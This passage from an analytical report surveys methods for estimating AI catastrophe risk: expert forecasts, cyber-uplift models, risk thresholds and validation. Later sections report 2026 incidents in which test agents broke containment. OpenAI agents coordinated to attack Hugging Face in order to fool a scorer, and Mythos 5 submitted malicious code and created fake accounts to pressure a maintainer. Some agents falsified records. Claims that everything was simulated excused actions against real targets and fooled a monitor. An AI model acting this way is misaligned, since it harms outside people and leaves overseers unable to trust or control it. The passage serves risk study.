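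Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, reach a similar diagnosis about a different question, whether AGI will transform society at all. They trace the disagreement to beliefs about history and technological change, such as whether exponential trends continue or level off, and suggest counting a wider range of people as experts. A historian of technology may know more than a programmer about how quickly factories adopted electricity. Including a wider range of experts would improve an elicitation but would not necessarily bring the answers closer together.

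### The track record

Early forecasts of AI were poor. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database of 257 going back to the 1950s. They gave each a single date. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

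A 2012 forecast that AGI was 15 to 25 years away points to a date between 2027 and 2037, which no longer seems unreasonable. Even if AGI arrives in that period, the forecast would be weak evidence of skill, because people had been giving the same answer for decades. Armstrong and Sotala thought the lack of skill was due to the task itself. People who predict AGI may wait a whole career to learn whether they were right, whereas weather forecasters find out the next day.

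Forecasts about narrower milestones have had a mixed record. The 2016 survey asked 352 researchers about 32 such milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers the year after ChatGPT appeared and judged the overall pace they had predicted "just right". In the 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI did so in July 2025. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

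The same forecasters expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so the error was not a general bias against technology. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat simply assuming that nothing would change or that recent trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat assuming that trends would continue.

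Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on several benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best system scored 40.7 per cent. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low.

By late 2026, AI had progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but also too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most people expected, but it reached 94 per cent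 by September. In the December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and several concern mathematics, where progress was especially fast. Most forecasters in the review correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by this point, a success that matters more for risk. They underestimated what AI could do but not how quickly it would change the economy, and a forecast of catastrophe depends on both.

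### Does skill at short-term questions carry over?

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the most accurate forecasters in the tournament agreed about extinction, which would have been a reason to trust them. It found no such pattern, and the correlations between short-term accuracy and views on the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Some other kind of skill may still help, and 38 questions are not many, but so far a good record on benchmarks is no reason to prefer one person's estimate of catastrophe to another's.

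The sceptics' mistakes about AI progress give them some reason to raise their estimates. The 2026 panel's median estimates of the risk by 2100 were 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress. Someone who accepts these medians, ignores intermediate rates of progress, and gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 per cent. If recent results raised that chance to 60 per cent, the risk would rise to 6.8 per cent. This increase is substantial but tiny compared with the gap between the two groups in the 2023 follow-up. Most of that gap must come from disagreement about what capable systems would do and how well others would respond, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either.

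Nobody can score the catastrophe forecasts directly. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be consistent with both a 0.4 per cent forecast and a 12 per cent one. Even the outcomes of many comparable dangers would be only weak evidence about which forecaster was more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent dangers a 1 per cent chance and another gives each 0.1 per cent. If none happens, the second forecaster looks better, but that result had a 37 per cent chance under the first forecaster's estimates.

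### Are the probabilities fit for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They think governments should act on a probability only if there is good reason for others to accept it. One possible reason is a record of similar events, such as the accident statistics that car insurers use. AI has no such record, since no past event is similar enough to a species being driven extinct by its own machines. Another is a well-tested theory, such as the physics that lets astronomers calculate an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory predicts what an AGI would do. Estimates of extinction risk therefore rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some people have shown good judgement on ordinary political questions, where the results can be scored, but they deny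 that anyone has shown it on extinction.

"P(doom)" is popular shorthand for the probability that AI causes a disaster of this kind. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the journalist and economist Tim Harford (2026) suggests that people who cannot keep track of all the considerations simply make up a number.

Kaplan and Garrick treated a probability as a degree of confidence, so they would have accepted the number. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies, because a government has to decide whose confidence should count, and the tournament provides no way to choose.

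A government that refuses to put a figure on the risk still has to make decisions that depend on it. Suppose a testing programme costs $10 billion and would remove a fifth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, the expected benefit is p × 0.2 × $100 trillion, which exceeds the cost if p is above 0.05 per cent. A minister who accepts the other figures but rejects the programme as poor value is acting as if p were lower than that, and leaving this assumption unstated makes it harder for others to question.

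The reply is sound, but the minister doesn't need a precise estimate. The minister only needs to know whether the probability is above 0.05 per cent, and every median for 2100 in the table above is. A ban that cost $2 trillion and removed half the risk would be worth the money only if p were above 4 per cent. It would be justified if the AI experts' 12 per cent were right, but not if the superforecasters' 2.1 per cent were. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger here, because the decision depends on a difference that nobody has been able to resolve. Elicited probabilities therefore provide better support for cheap precautions than for decisions for or against very expensive ones.

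### Language models as simulated experts

Human panels are slow and tire easily. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing language models' forecasts of catastrophe. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The models repeat this every week, so their estimates can take account of new events.

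At launch there were four models, and the published figure is their median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares it with the human experts' answers to a similar question, about AI causing the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity:

| By the end of | Four language models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
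| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models disagreed among themselves too. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5 per cent.

The case for taking these figures seriously is that models now forecast ordinary events very well. In July 2026 one matched superforecasters on the Institute's benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a forecasting competition that August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models could not compete with the best people. De Neufville works with a company that enters such agents, but the leaderboard is public.

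These tests use questions that resolve within months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that researchers now need to learn how the models' skill declines on other kinds of question, such as conditional ones. Forecasts of catastrophe differ even more from the test questions. Among people, accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to views on long-term risk, and nobody has shown that this is different for models. Models that match superforecasters may simply have acquired the same limits.

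The models' forecasts also draw on some of the same evidence as the human panel's. The models learned from text that includes decades of argument about AI risk, and they can find the panel's published answers when they search the web. If a model gives a figure close to the experts', it may have reached it by reasoning or read it somewhere. Treating four models and a panel as five independent opinions would therefore count some of the same evidence several times. All four models at launch came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share errors that a wider selection would reveal.

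Using AI systems to forecast the dangers of AI is also circular. If developers had accidentally trained a model to play down its own risks, its forecasts would be least reliable in the case the exercise is meant to detect. The models' estimates show no obvious sign of this, since they are higher than the experts', but high estimates could also come from training on many alarming articles. Researchers could look for bias by asking each model about its own developer's systems and a rival's, then swapping the names and checking whether the answers change. This would detect simple favouritism, but not bias in a model that recognised the test, or errors that applied equally to all AI systems.

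## Estimating harm from systems that already exist

Analysts who study today's AI can specify much more than forecasters of AGI can. They can test a particular model, choose a type of criminal who might misuse it and a type of victim, and look at how much harm such criminals did before they had AI. The most detailed work so far is on cyberattacks, because there are many past attacks to learn from.

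These analysts usually want to know the uplift, meaning the increase in the frequency, success or harm of an activity that is due to AI assistance. In an invented example, criminals make 50 attempts a year at a certain type of fraud. Each attempt has four steps, and each step succeeds with probability 0.5 if the earlier ones have succeeded. A successful fraud costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm each year is:

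50 × 0.5⁴ × $2 million = $6.25 million

Suppose an AI assistant raises the probability of success at each step to 0.6:

50 × 0.6⁴ × $2 million = $12.96 million

Each step has improved by only 20 per cent, but the harm has more than doubled because the improvements multiply. If the AI had helped with just one step, the harm would have risen to $7.5 million. Multiplication also helps the defenders. If they halved the criminals' success at just one step, from 0.6 to 0.3, the harm would fall to $6.48 million, close to where it started.

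### From a list of attacks to a simulation

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps for building such an estimate from evidence. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied them to AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

Analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. One set of standard categories gives 560 combinations, far too many to model. Murray and colleagues removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favoured attacks that had been common in the past. They ended up with nine scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best hackers.

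The second step is to break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

The researchers divide the probability of success further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 kinds of tactic. Smaller steps are easier to match to a test of an AI model. But if experts imagine different routes through the same attack, their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. They therefore stop dividing once an expert could reasonably estimate the probability of each step.

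The next step is to estimate the baseline, the level of harm when attackers get no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues took their figures from past cases and from reports by police, government agencies and security companies. These sources have gaps, since attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. An expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad figures, the researchers gave one expert 12 probabilities, three of them deliberately wrong. The expert challenged all three, which is encouraging, although the researchers ran this test with only one person.

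The fourth step links the parts of the model to test results. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks with 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty, using the fastest human team's time on each task for Cybench. Neither benchmark tests skill at deceiving people, although some of the scenarios depend on it.

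Experts then estimate the uplift. They suppose that a particular task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, then estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to succeed at a given step. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, giving estimates in two rounds. A single scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. The work was so slow that the human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five different cybersecurity experts.

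The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run takes all its inputs from the same expert, so a pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. This preserves some of the correlation that the bowtie model of loss of control left out. The output is a range of estimates for the expected yearly loss in dollars. Murray and colleagues calculated this range for attackers without AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers whose AI could solve every task selected from the two benchmarks.

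### What the nine models showed

Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in invoice fraud by amateurs, where AI can help write personalised emails. The estimates were considerably higher still for AI that could solve all the selected tasks. Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a difference, so seven out of nine does not measure how much cybercrime AI assists.

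AI can raise the harm through any of the four factors in the formula, and none of them was the main cause across all the scenarios. Nor did AI consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Murray and colleagues also report three broader measures:

- efficacy uplift, the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it
- volume uplift, the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it
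- target uplift, the extent to which AI lets attackers move on to larger or better-defended victims

In the fraud example, the efficacy uplift is 0.1296 ÷ 0.0625, or about 2.07. If AI also raised the number of attempts from 50 to 75, the volume uplift would be 1.5, and the two uplifts together would multiply the harm by 3.1, to $19.4 million. Target uplift has no such formula. Murray and colleagues looked for it by comparing attacks on small and large organisations, and found no clear sign of it in ransomware attacks and mixed evidence in attacks on infrastructure.

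In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were in some cases more than ten times the language model's. Their estimates of probabilities differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss from each attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if three quantities are each 70 per cent too low, their product is 97 per cent too low.

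The human experts also disagreed with one another about quantities, especially on harder tasks. A few very high estimates pulled their average above the range that contained the middle half of the simulated results. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Nobody knows whether the experts or the language model came closer to the truth. If the experts did, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

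In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce the harm. The language model's explanation was that unreliable tools might get in skilled attackers' way. Part of the reduction, however, comes from how the model expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as losses, the simulation uses a distribution whose mean is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

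Suppose the baseline loss is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $10 million, with a mean of $3.1 million. Suppose the language model then estimates that the most likely loss with AI is $2.2 million, in a range from $1 million to $4 million, with a mean of $2.3 million. The most likely loss has gone up, but the mean loss has gone down because the new range leaves out the very expensive attacks.

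Murray and colleagues advise using the figures to set priorities rather than basing decisions on their exact values, though a range that is too narrow can also change how the scenarios rank. The links between test scores and harm may be more useful than the 2025 results, because an analyst can enter a newer model's scores without consulting the experts again, at least until a model solves the hardest task they considered.

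### Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

A company or regulator may only need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards, rather than a figure in dollars. Companies often define such thresholds with words like "meaningful" or "significant", which people can interpret differently. A few have used numbers. The AI company Magic, for example, refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks.

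Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using a Bayesian network. Analysts break the threshold into variables they can measure or estimate, connect those that affect one another, and finish with a variable for the level of risk, which might be low, medium, high or intolerable. When new evidence arrives, they update the whole network.

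A small invented network for phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money, might have two causes:

| AI makes convincing messages cheap | Email filters keep up | Probability that phishing losses double |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 |
| No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.02 |

Suppose the threshold is a doubling of losses. At first, the analysts think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI makes convincing messages cheap to produce and, independently, an 80 per cent chance that filters keep up. The probability of crossing the threshold is then about 12 per cent. If a test shows that convincing messages are cheap to produce, it rises to 20 per cent. If the filters then start to fail, it rises to 60 per cent. The analysts can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If they knew only that losses had doubled, the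 probability that the filters had failed would rise from 20 to 59 per cent, so they would know to check the filters first.

The probabilities can combine opinion with data. An expert might estimate that 30 per cent of messages will fool the recipient, with the confidence of having seen 3 out of 10 succeed. If 12 out of 20 messages then succeed in a trial, the new estimate is (3 + 12) / (10 + 20), or 50 per cent.

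Jackson and colleagues collected evidence that could be used in a network model of phishing. In one experiment they cite, 54 per cent of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. Messages written by human experts did about as well as the AI system's. An industry group recorded about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020. The experiment is better evidence about AI, because the rise in attacks could have many other causes and is measured from more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

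A network cannot fix a badly defined threshold. Jackson and colleagues' sample threshold includes "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and they acknowledge that this threshold has some of the faults they criticise in companies' thresholds. People also have to decide how much risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society rather than statistics.

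### Choosing between the two methods

Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, so the methods differ mainly in the question each is meant to answer. The scenario method follows one type of attack in detail and estimates the yearly loss. A bank could use it to decide which step of an attack to guard against. The threshold method covers the wider contest between attackers and defenders, which suits a regulator deciding whether to step in. Its networks can include improvements in defence, which Murray and colleagues left out of their nine models. They also assumed that attackers could get round an AI model's safeguards.

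The methods can be combined. If a regulator set a threshold of $10 million a year for the fraud in the first example, the scenario method's estimate of the harm would be below it without AI and above it with AI. Because the inputs are uncertain, the regulator would also want to know the probability that the harm exceeds $10 million, and that probability could be one of the variables in a threshold network.

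Jackson and colleagues, who include developers of each method, compared the two in a 2026 paper that drew on an expert workshop. They conclude that different questions need different models, and warn that both methods cover only part of the risk. There is no agreed way to tell when a set of scenarios is large enough, even for cyberattacks, so many totals may be lower bounds.

For example, suppose the harm from nine scenarios adds up to $400 million a year and the threshold is $1 billion. The regulator cannot conclude that the total harm is below the threshold, because the missing scenarios might add another $600 million. If the nine added up to $1.2 billion, the regulator could conclude that the harm was above the threshold without modelling any more scenarios.

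Even treating the results as a warning depends on the nine estimates being right. Murray and colleagues counted only economic damage, which makes their totals too low as a measure of all harm. But they assumed that defenders would not adapt and that attackers would have unrestricted access to the AI, which may make the totals too high. A lower bound on total harm is also not necessarily a lower bound on uplift, because AI might reduce the harm in some of the scenarios they left out.

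### What carries over to loss of control

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* includes loss of control among the risks its method should cover, but acknowledges that this risk has no baseline in the usual sense. People could not lose control of advanced AI before it existed, so the earlier rate is zero. The cyber models express uplift as a multiple of the baseline, and with a baseline of zero that approach would always give an estimate of zero. Murray and colleagues have the same difficulty with attacks that nobody has yet attempted. Analysts then have to estimate the rate itself, which is much harder than estimating a change in a known rate.

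Even for cyberattacks, the baseline is becoming harder to observe, because once criminals use AI routinely, new data will no longer show what they could have done without it. The workshop paper suggests that researchers may eventually have to measure uplift by recruiting people and comparing how they perform with and without AI.

Loss of control also has no agreed list of steps comparable to MITRE ATT&CK. Barrett and Baum's fault tree has six conditions, Carlsmith's argument has six premises and the June 2026 bowtie has six threats, but the lists differ. Someone who tests how well an AI system hides its goals can use the result directly in the bowtie, where deception is one of the threats, but would have to work out where it belongs in the other two lists.

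The actor is also uncertain in a loss of control. In the cyber scenarios, people with familiar motives use AI as a tool, but here the AI system may itself be the actor, or a company may gradually give it too much authority. The estimate then needs to replace "attempts per attacker" with another measure, such as how often a system tries to get round a restriction.

An analyst could still use much of the method for a known system. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 100,000 tasks a year, and the agent tries to get round a restriction in one task out of 10,000. Monitoring misses one attempt in ten, and a second safeguard fails to stop one in ten of those. The company should expect 0.1 successful attempts a year. A newer model makes half as many attempts but is better at avoiding notice, so monitoring misses four in ten and the expected number doubles to 0.2. The company can make this comparison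 using the old model as the baseline, without any history of lost control.

This calculation is less useful for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Copies of one model are more alike than separate criminals, so if one copy finds a weakness, all of them may be able to exploit it at once. The average number of successes is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a single very large failure. The cyber models have a milder form of this problem because they estimate average losses, and their developers recommend modelling rare, extreme losses separately. For loss of control, extreme outcomes are the main reason to do the analysis.

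The method also covers only about the next year. Its developers accept that it favours familiar scenarios, but argue that new kinds of attack will probably account for only a small part of the risk in that time. That argument is much weaker for a forecast to 2070, the period the bowtie covers, because the systems in use by then may have little in common with those analysts can test now. The developers also do not claim that the method works for harms that build up through many small effects, such as labour market disruption. A gradual loss of control seems to be one of these harms.

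## Checking an analysis against tests and incidents

Nobody can check a model of AGI catastrophe against past cases, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records, because no such catastrophe has happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for these outcomes to validate the model would defeat its purpose, which is to help people avoid them. The experts at their workshop found no full solution, but they suggested several partial checks.

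### Checks that do not need a catastrophe

In backtesting, analysts give a model the data available at some past date and compare its predictions with what happened next. They can do this for smaller events such as cyberattacks, although sources differ widely on the damage and rarely record whether AI played a part. Accurate predictions of smaller events are little evidence that a model is right about catastrophes. Suppose two models both correctly predict 12 minor AI incidents in a year, but the chance that an incident grows into a catastrophe is one in 1,000 in the first model and one in a million in the second. The chance of a year with no catastrophe is then 98.8 per cent under the first model and almost 100 per cent under the second, so a year without one gives analysts almost no reason to prefer either model.

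Sensitivity analysis means changing an input to see how much the result changes. In the Bayesian network described earlier, the housing association pays 9.2 per cent of false invoices. If the manager fails to look twice as often, that figure rises only to 9.4 per cent, but if the agent accepts twice as many false invoices, the figure doubles to 18.4 per cent. An analyst with a week for research should therefore spend it studying the agent. That advice depends on the diagram, though. If the manager checked the bank's statements and no longer needed the agent's report, doubling the manager's lapses would double the share of false invoices paid, from 2 to 4 per cent.

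Analysts can also check whether the ranking of causes is stable. One way to rank them is by Shapley value, which divides a change in the result among the inputs. To calculate it, the analyst changes the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect across those orders.

Suppose an agent gets round a restriction if it tries to and monitoring misses the attempt. An old model tries in 10 per cent of tests and monitoring misses 20 per cent of its attempts, so it succeeds in 2 per cent of tests. For a new model, one group of experts estimates these figures at 20 and 50 per cent, so it would succeed in 10 per cent. An analyst can divide the 8-point increase between attempts and monitoring by changing one figure at a time, but the result depends on the order. Changing the attempt rate first attributes 2 points to attempts and 6 to monitoring, while changing monitoring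 first attributes 5 to attempts and 3 to monitoring. Averaged over both orders, monitoring accounts for 4.5 of the 8 points. Now suppose a second group of experts puts both of the new model's figures at 30 per cent. The success rate is similar, at 9 per cent, but by the same method attempts account for 5 of the 7 extra points. The developer would still not know whether attempts or monitoring was the larger problem to fix.

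Comparing several models helps when they rest on different assumptions. If the models agree, analysts can be more confident, and if they disagree, the assumption on which they differ is probably the one to investigate. Weather forecasters also average their models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Analysts of AI catastrophe have no comparable record of predictions, so their weights would be opinions. Agreement is also weak evidence when one model's inputs come from another, as the inputs to the bowtie model of loss of control came from earlier expert estimates.

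The last of these checks covers one component of the risk model at a time. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the result of an uplift study, such as one on novice hackers, with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model. If the result were added first, the estimate would match it automatically.

### What a clean test record can show

Developers often test a system thousands of times and see no serious failure. If p is the chance of failure in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with 3,000 clean runs, an analyst sets that chance to 5 per cent:

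(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1 per cent per run (roughly 3/n, where n is the number of clean runs). The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the tests cannot rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which would produce about 1,000 failures in a million uses. That may be tolerable if a failure means a wrongly addressed email. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the developer would need about three million clean runs just to bring the bound down to one expected failure in a million uses.

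The bound also depends on how the developer ran and graded the tests. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the task alone determines whether the agent fails, the developer has only 30 independent results and the bound rises to 9.5 per cent. If the grading software detects only half of the failures, the original bound doubles to 0.2 per cent.

More runs do not help if the tests differ from the deployment domain. Suppose every test has a permitted solution, but 1 per cent of real tasks have none, and the agent breaks a rule in 30 per cent of those. A million uses would produce 3,000 failures, three times as many as the bound allows, and the tests would not reveal any of them, however often the developer ran them.

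### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them, but breaks a rule in 0.5 per cent of all other runs, including those in real use. The developer will measure a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a fifth of the rate in real use. If the model recognised every test, the developer would measure no failures, whatever the rate in real use.

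Recognising tests can also distort results in the other direction, because a model may treat harmful actions as acceptable when nobody real seems to be affected. Suppose another model breaks rules in 30 per cent of the runs it takes to be simulated and in 1 per cent of the rest. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the measured rate is about 24 per cent. If it never mistakes real life for a simulation, the real rate is 1 per cent, so the tests greatly overstate the danger. If it makes that mistake one time in ten, the real rate is 3.9 per cent. In the summer of 2026, several developers and testers learned that this kind of mistake happens in practice.

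### Three investigations in 2026

The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which an agent typically has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. In each case, agents acted against real outside systems or people, and investigators found that the testers had relied on a false assumption.

OpenAI's tests in July relied on the agents being isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined the case for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also found that many of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be solved in the permitted way.

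The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. They joined because it might help the group, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. An analyst who assumed each agent pursued only its own score would have missed this cooperation.

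Wijk and colleagues report several limits to their evidence. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained records that agents had falsified, though all the cases they found were small trials. There was so much material that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and could not rule out that it misled them. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

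In September, Anthropic published its own analysis of four incidents involving seven runs. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation, but it later decided it had relied too heavily on those statements.

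The new evidence came from restarting the models partway through the original transcripts with details changed. Stronger signs that the setting was real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was included in the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A third model had stopped by itself once it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

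Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in biased ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued a narrow task recklessly. It found no coordination, no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately left internet access on during its test, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the agents to avoid it. The test was therefore safe only if the agents kept to the simulated network of their own accord. AISI found that they did not in ten of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software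 project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

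### Counting such cases

These events are hard to turn into a failure rate. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including ones from ordinary training and testing, and found no other case as serious as the seven runs, which gives a rate of about one in 69 million. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet found six of the seven, a rate of about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about one run in five. Each figure is correct for the runs it describes, but an analyst who wants to predict what will happen in real use has to decide which runs resemble it.

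Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The company warns against reading these as rates for real use. The software that ran the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set such tasks. In every harmful run, the model also wrote, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

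Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of alignment failures even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right if the aim is to show that a model is willing to act this way, because Mythos 5 had also cited a simulation to excuse its behaviour when its targets were real. The recommendation does not resolve Anthropic's doubts about the percentages.

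According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement in newer models comes from better training or from the models noticing that they are in a test. An analyst can lower the risk estimate for real use if training is the reason, but should leave it unchanged if the models are recognising the test.

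### What the incidents support

All three cases fit a small fault tree with three conditions joined by an AND gate: the agents had a route to the outside, they used it against real people or systems, and nobody stopped them in time. Observers disagree about which condition matters most.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's had an accidental connection, and AISI's had a deliberate one. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he says. Anthropic thinks isolation would have prevented its incidents, but it treats the models' behaviour as a second failure. Its checks before release missed this behaviour, which it regards as a more severe form of faults it already knew about. Ajeya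 Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, takes a graver view, calling it a major warning shot that might be the last. She was writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Martin's explanation and Anthropic's are compatible, since removing any one condition would have prevented the harm. For someone analysing AGI, the agents' behaviour matters more than the faulty isolation, because many deployed agents need internet access for their work and so meet the first condition by design. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. But in Anthropic's tests on ordinary programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in about 60 per cent of runs, so the problem also occurs outside hacking exercises.

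The incidents also bear on the assumption in many risk models that copies of a system fail independently. Among 533 agents already active on the shared message board when the Hugging Face attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. A model should count this as one large failure, because counting hundreds of separate failures would imply that the agents had each decided independently to join.

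The second assumption is that safeguards fail independently of the behaviour they are meant to catch. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. With the model's written reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. The written claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor as well.

None of this gives the probability of an existential catastrophe. The agents were pursuing test scores, and people could still cut off their access. A permanent loss of control would require several further steps, such as agents keeping their access after people had noticed, and the incidents provide little evidence about whether those steps could happen.

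How far incidents like these should change a risk estimate depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5 per cent probability of existential catastrophe, and thinks the incidents had a 90 per cent chance of happening by 2026 if the world is heading for one. If they had a 60 per cent chance of happening when the world is not heading for one, the estimate should rise to 7.3 per cent. If that chance was only 10 per cent, the estimate should rise to 32 per cent. An analyst who chooses these figures after the event can justify almost any revision.

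### Deciding in advance when to revise

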